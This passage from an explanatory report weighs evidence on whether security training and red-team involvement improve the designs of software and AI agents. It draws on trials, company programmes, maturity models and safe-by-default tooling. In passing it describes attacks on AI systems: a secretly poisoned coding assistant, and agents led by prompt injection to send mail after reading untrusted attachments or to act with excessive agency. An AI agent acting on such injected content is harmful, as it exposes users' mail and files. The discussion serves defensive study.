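1. A red-teamer gives the team a short lesson on attacks and joins its design session, for a day in total.
2. The team spends the same amount of time on an online course and a threat-modelling checklist, without an attacker.
3. The team works as usual.

The comparison between the first two groups matters most. If researchers compared the first group only with the third, they could not tell whether the attacker had helped or the team had just benefited from a day spent thinking about security. Researchers could make the groups more alike by matching teams on experience before assigning them. *Beyond Automation* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers paired 40 penetration testers by experience, then randomly chose which member of each pair would work with a language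 model.

Six months later, every team would design a second system, such as an assistant that reads customers' mail and company files, from the same brief. No attacker would help, and the brief would not mention security, because the trial should measure whether developers think of security unprompted. *Aware but Unprepared* (2025) uses a similar approach with students, who complete ordinary programming tasks with an AI assistant that the researchers have secretly poisoned.

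Experts who did not know which group a team belonged to would count the serious design flaws that remained. They would need a list of correct answers, so the brief could come from a deliberately vulnerable application, such as AzureGoat or Vulnerable Bank, which *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* uses. The teams would then build prototypes with their usual coding agents, and testers would run the same attacks and useful tasks on each prototype. Over the following year, the researchers could record each team's repeat-finding rate on its real products.

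The analysis should include every team that the researchers assigned, even those that missed the training. Most people who signed up at Loyola did not finish, and Jost and colleagues excluded 30 of the 189 developers who completed the task because they had not used the assigned tools. Dropping such people can make the groups less comparable and can make a programme look better than it would be in practice. Teams in one company may also share what they have learned with teams in another group, so it would be safer to assign each department or company to a group as a whole, although this would require a larger trial.

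Suppose 30% of the teams with a checklist remove the most serious flaw from their second design, and the trial is meant to detect a rise to 60% among teams that worked with an attacker. By the usual statistical standards, that requires about 42 teams per group, or 126 across the three groups. Detecting a rise to only 45% would require about 160 per group. With three developers to a team, even the smaller trial needs 378 people.

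Recruiting them would be hard. *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans* (2026) describes recruitment as particularly challenging in software research, and Jost and colleagues got only 159 usable results after Upwork invited 2,138 people. An easier first step would be to have individual developers spend an afternoon with either an attacker or a checklist, then test them some weeks later on a single drawing with known flaws. This test could not show whether a real team would act on what it found, but if developers who had worked with the attacker did no better than those who had used the checklist, the full trial would be hard to justify.

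## Company programmes: how results are measured at work

A company that trains its own developers can rarely recruit 126 teams for a trial, so it must judge the training by what it can measure at work. The measures that are easiest to collect are the least informative. Donald Kirkpatrick, an American researcher on workplace training, distinguished four levels of result: reaction (whether people liked the course), learning (whether they know more), behaviour (whether they work differently) and results (whether the organisation is better off). Attendance ranks below all four, since people can sit through a course and learn nothing.

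| Measure | Kirkpatrick's level | What else could explain a good figure |
|---|---|---|
| Attendance | None | The course was compulsory |
| Satisfaction | Reaction | The attacks were fun to watch |
| Test scores | Learning | People remember definitions but would miss the flaw in a drawing |
| Misuse cases written, designs reviewed before coding | Behaviour | Teams fill in the forms to get approval |
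| Repeat-finding rate | Results | Testers looked less hard |
| Serious flaws per release | Results | Releases got smaller |
| Time to repair | Results | Teams fixed only the easy flaws |
| Incidents | Results | The company was lucky, or did not notice an attack |

A company can make the behaviour measures harder to satisfy with paperwork by counting the reviews that changed a design. For the repeat-finding rate, it needs to count the opportunities to repeat a flaw as well as the repeats. Suppose developers have learned not to let an assistant send mail without approval. They then build 30 features that can send something, and testers find the old flaw in six, a rate of 20%. If the same developers build only ten such features the next year and repeat the flaw in two, repeats have fallen by two-thirds, but the rate is still 20% and the developers are no better at avoiding the flaw.

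### Why more findings can be good news

Reviewers may find more flaws after training even when both the designs and the reviews have improved. Suppose a company's designs contain 20 serious flaws in a year, and its reviewers catch eight. After training, the designs contain 15, and the reviewers catch 12. The number of serious flaws that go into products has dropped from 12 to three, but a manager who sees only the reviewers' findings will see a rise from eight to 12 and may conclude that the training made things worse.

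Two reviewers who examine the same designs separately can estimate the total number of flaws by comparing their lists. If the first finds 12 flaws, the second finds 10, and 8 are on both lists, the first reviewer found 80% of the flaws the second found. If the first reviewer also found 80% of all the flaws, there are 15. The true number is probably higher, because both reviewers will miss some flaws that are hard for anyone to spot.

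Microsoft's surge of fixes in November 2026 suggests that detection can change enormously, because its developers had surely not become 20 times more careless in a year.

The same problem affects Microsoft's best-known evidence for early security work. In 2004 the company introduced its Security Development Lifecycle, a set of practices for its development teams. It later reported that new versions of Windows and its database software had fewer publicly disclosed vulnerabilities than their predecessors. Outsiders found many of these flaws, so Microsoft did not fully control the count. However, the products and the number of people attacking them also changed between versions. Training is one of ten practices in the current lifecycle, alongside threat modelling and the use of proven security features, so even a real improvement would not show how much the training contributed.

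### Whether developers work differently

In *Incorporating software security* (2022), Weir, Becker and Blair tested three short workshops on 88 developers in eight organisations, which ranged from a surveying company with 20 staff to a government department with 6,000. None of the groups worked specifically on AI. First, the developers played a game in which they chose security improvements for a product and learned which attacks those improvements would stop. Next, they asked "Who might do what bad thing to whom?" about their own project and voted on which threats were most likely and most harmful. Finally, they worked out how to persuade product managers, who usually decide what developers spend their time on.

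Before the workshops, six of the eight groups were not assessing threats. Afterwards, six were doing so on their current projects, and for four of them this was a major change. Six groups also got product managers more involved in security. A web company, for example, began offering its clients gold, silver and bronze levels of protection. The groups that knew least about security gained the most.

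The workshops did not require a security expert, so it is unclear whether an orange team needs an attacker. The developers listed threats with little guidance. Sessions led by line managers had more effect than those led by developers or security specialists, but this comparison is weak because there were only eight groups. Weir and colleagues could not check whether the lists were complete or accurate. Developers like the 27 who never mentioned prompt injection in their interviews would probably leave it out. The researchers also write that they have no evidence that the products became safer.

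An earlier study looked at whether such changes last. Weir, Becker and colleagues, in *Interventions for Long Term Software Security*, gave three teams six hours of workshops over three months and asked for interviews a year later. Two teams agreed:

- The first still checked outside software libraries for known vulnerabilities. It had stopped its regular study of common web flaws because it had no time to fix what people found. It had also dropped an experiment in which one developer secretly planted flaws to test the code reviews, after the team accused someone of sabotage over a genuine mistake.
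- The second, which trains newcomers to the industry, now started projects with a threat-modelling exercise and taught the method to each new group.

The third team started with good security and made no identifiable changes to its process or product. All these findings come from the teams' own accounts, and the researchers designed the workshops they were evaluating.

Weir and colleagues also describe two failures that look more like orange-team work. In the first, studied by Türpe and colleagues, a consultant ran a penetration test and a workshop for 37 members of a large project. The results were discouraging, mainly because the consultant pointed out problems but offered few solutions. In the second, studied by Poller and colleagues, consultants had to challenge and teach a team of about 15 developers about security issues in their product, without advising them on how to change their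 routines. The developers were under pressure to add features, and their normal way of working had no place for a goal like "improve security".

Both cases involved existing products, so they do not show how well a review before coding works. They suggest that a red-teamer should help redesign the product as well as find the flaw, and that someone with authority must give the developers time. The developers at IBM described the same need.

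### Whether security improves

Few field studies follow a programme as far as security outcomes. Stevens, Votipka and colleagues, in *The Battle for New York* (2018), did so at New York City Cyber Command, the agency that defends the city government's computer systems. Twenty-five of its 67 staff took an hour-long class in threat modelling, then spent an hour with a researcher applying the method to their own jobs. Thirty days later, 20 of them said they used its ideas routinely, and 21 had carried out at least one of the protections they had planned. The researchers then examined the agency's records for 120 days after the study:

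- Staff installed sensors on 1,331 machines that nobody had been monitoring. The sensors revealed 541 intrusion attempts, and the engineer in charge thought that any of them could have led to a successful attack or an outage.
- The agency required a second proof of identity, as well as a password, for 80 accounts. This stopped attempts to take over five accounts with special privileges.
- The agency invited outside researchers to attack one of its web services for 24 hours. They found three unknown vulnerabilities, which it fixed.

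The 541 intrusion attempts are a good example of better detection. They can't be compared with an earlier figure because those machines previously had no sensors. The study had no comparison group, and the agency might have introduced some of these protections anyway, since extra login checks are standard advice. Stevens and colleagues point out, however, that the agency had been following the required security standards and still had not taken these steps.

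One of the researchers worked for the agency, and two agency leaders judged the quality of the staff's plans. Most participants defended networks, and none of the protections involved redesigning an AI system, so the results are only indirect evidence for an orange team. Stevens's doctoral dissertation, *Optimizing Proactive Measures for Security Operations* (2020), describes the same study with the same 120-day limit, so it remains unclear whether the staff kept using the method after that.

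Amazon's cloud division, AWS, runs a security champion scheme for software developers called Security Guardians, in which volunteers on product teams help their colleagues with threat models and check their work before the official security review. AWS reported in 2023 that the scheme had led to 22.5% fewer medium and high-severity findings in those reviews, and that the reviews took about 26.9% less time. Reviewers can block a product's launch, so teams have a strong reason to follow their Guardian's advice.

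Fewer findings at the official review are a useful result if a Guardian has already found the flaws and the team has fixed them. But the figures do not show whether the original designs improved, and AWS does not say how many products they cover, over what period, or how it made the comparison. Teams with volunteers may also have already cared more about security. *How to build a Security Guardians program to distribute security ownership*, from AWS, suggests starting with teams that already prioritise security, as one way to get early results. This is sensible management, but comparing those teams with the rest would make the programme look more effective than it is. AWS could get a fairer comparison by choosing at random which teams start first.

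A Guardian spends an average of 3.5 hours a month on the role, or about five working days a year, and each security review takes roughly another four hours. Amazon keeps volunteers interested with awards, coloured belts and a newsletter that tells senior managers about their contributions. It lists how many reviews each Guardian has completed, which could encourage some to do many quick ones.

### Savings that companies report

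McGraw and Routh, in *Software [In]security*, describe a programme at a large, unnamed financial firm. The firm asked managers to nominate their best developers for security training. Those who passed a test became responsible for teaching their colleagues. The programme also included architectural risk analysis, code-scanning tools and standard security designs. The firm measured its own repair times and found that a defect took 3.2 hours to fix during development and 32 hours after release. It calculated that by the fourth year the programme was saving $15.6 million a year on an investment of $200,000.

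A tenfold difference is more believable than Wright's hundredfold one because it comes from the firm's own work. At $100 an hour, catching a defect during development would save $2,880, so the 20 developers in the earlier example would have to catch about 11 such defects to recover the $32,000 cost of their training. But repair times don't measure how many defects the training prevented, and the defects missed during development may have been harder to fix at any stage.

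The total saving is harder to believe. To save that much at the same hourly rate, the firm would have to catch about 5,400 defects a year that would otherwise have reached its live systems. The $200,000 also seems too small to include everyone's time, since it would pay for only 250 days of developers' work. Team leaders saw each other's scores every month and began to compete, which may have encouraged them to fix problems but also gave them a reason to report fewer. McGraw's employer sold software-security services, so a large return was good advertising.

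Routh and McGraw later wrote about costs again, this time with the president of the health insurer Aetna, where Routh ran security. According to SecurityWeek, their article puts the cost of fixing a defect at $139 during requirements and $7,136 during testing. These amounts belong to the series that Bossavit criticised, and the ratio between them was already in NASA's 2004 report. Aetna is therefore unlikely to have measured them itself, and they should not count as a second success. The SecurityWeek columnist and McGraw both worked for Synopsys, which sold software-testing tools.

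### What AI companies disclose

Public accounts of AI security programmes mostly describe what companies teach or test. The accounts of OpenAI's and NVIDIA's courses, Google's primer and Microsoft's review of the redesigned Recall do not report whether developers made fewer mistakes in their next design. Amazon's figures measure an outcome, but they do not separate AI products from its other products. The companies may have better evidence in their own records or in other publications.

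Outside reviewers disclose a little more. Trail of Bits' *AI/ML Security* lists a three-week review of OpenAI's OpenClaw and a five-week review of the memory system in Google's Private AI Compute, both from September 2026. The firm says it retests fixes and recommends process changes that should prevent the next class of bug. A retest shows whether the client fixed a particular flaw. To find out whether the client's developers had learned anything, Trail of Bits would have to check one of their later designs for the same kind of mistake.

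A company could publish such a result without revealing how to attack its products. For example, it might report that testers found excessive agency in 10 of 40 new agents last year and 4 of 40 this year, with equally thorough tests in both years by people who did not run the training. Those figures would not prove that the training caused the drop, because the models and tools would have changed too.

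### What maturity models count

Many companies compare their security programmes using a maturity model, a structured list of activities that such a programme might include. McGraw, Migues and West, in *Building Security in Maturity Model (BSIMM) Version 9*, call theirs a "measuring stick for software security". Weir, Migues and colleagues, in *Infiltrating Security into Development*, explain that assessors interview about 20 people at a company, then record which of the listed activities it carries out. The 2020 version listed 121 activities. By then, assessors had completed 322 assessments of 211 companies, which had about 675,000 developers between them.

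BSIMM describes what companies do, while OWASP's Software Assurance Maturity Model (SAMM) prescribes what they should do. A company using SAMM assesses itself and then tries to advance through the model's levels. Both models can help a manager notice a gap, such as a lack of design reviews, and can show how common a practice is. Few BSIMM companies use misuse cases in testing, which Wright and Cremen both recommended, even though all of them have a dedicated software security group.

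However, an activity count does not show whether the activities work. A company that writes a misuse case for every new feature and one that writes three a year could get credit for the same activity, and either could still release a chatbot that trusts the customer's browser. BSIMM's data contain no count of flaws, so researchers cannot use them to check whether companies with more activities have safer products. *Exploring the Shift in Security Responsibility*, by Weir, Migues and Williams, uses the data to argue for security champions in development teams, but the data show only what companies have adopted.

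Weir and colleagues cite Kwon and Johnson, who studied 2,386 healthcare organisations and found that those that invested in security before an incident had fewer security failures than those that invested afterwards. This comes closer to showing whether security work reduces failures, though organisations that plan ahead may also be better run in other ways.

Black Duck (2026), which now publishes BSIMM, announced the 16th edition in February, highlighting AI-generated code and changing training methods. Black Duck says the edition covers 128 activities at more than 100 firms. A company that replaced annual courses with short lessons, for instance, would be changing its activities, but it would still have to find out whether its developers learned more. Black Duck sells security products and training, so it benefits when companies decide they need to do more.

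### Should companies build safer tools instead?

Christoph Kern and others at Google have a more basic objection to programmes like these. They argue that, where possible, a company should give its developers tools that make a flaw impossible or very difficult to introduce, instead of relying on thousands of people to remember how to avoid it.

Suppose a company's websites have 10,000 places where a program puts a visitor's text on a page. If the text contains code and the program does not neutralise it, the code may run in another visitor's browser. Developers who handle this correctly 99.9% of the time will leave ten flaws. Training that halves their error rate will still leave five, and an attacker may need only one. The developers will forget some of what they learned, and new developers who never took the course will join.

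A safe library accepts only text of a special type, which developers can create only through functions that neutralise any code. A program that passes in ordinary text will not compile. Security specialists check the library and the few places that need an exception, instead of inspecting all 10,000 places. Parameterised queries offer similar protection against SQL injection, and memory-safe languages prevent many memory errors. The protection is the same for a tired developer, a new employee and a coding agent, provided that they use the approved tools.

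Research on developers offers some support for this. Weir and colleagues cite an experiment by Oliveira and colleagues with 47 developers, who introduced vulnerabilities mainly because they were thinking about normal use and gave security low priority. The researchers concluded that reminders when developers need them would help more than training. Companies also seem to be moving towards common tools. IT Security Guru (2026) reports that the number of BSIMM organisations that set standard technology stacks, the approved combinations of software on which developers build, rose by more than 40%.

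The objection is strong for well-understood coding mistakes. A company that has taught the same lesson three times and still finds the flaw should probably stop repeating the course and change the tool. But whoever designs that tool needs to know how the attack works and what developers will accept. This is also orange-team work, similar to the role Kalin and colleagues proposed, in which the team creates patterns for others to use. A small group of experts can do it, so the objection is a better argument against training every developer in depth than against having an orange team.

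AI already has a few safe defaults, such as the SafeTensors format for model files. Even that format needed review by people who could think like attackers, and Trail of Bits spent two weeks on it in March 2023. Agents have far fewer such protections. Nobody has found an equivalent of the parameterised query for prompt injection. CaMeL and CapLite come closest, but agents did much less useful work with them in tests. A company can still set its own defaults, such as starting agents with no tools or requiring approval for every outgoing message.

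Such defaults also depend on facts that their designers may not know. A library could require every document to carry a label showing whether it came from outside the company, and refuse to let an agent send mail after reading one that did. At the pump company, staff save customers' attachments in the shared sales folder. A developer who did not know this would label the whole folder as internal, and the library would then let an agent send mail after reading a customer's attachment.
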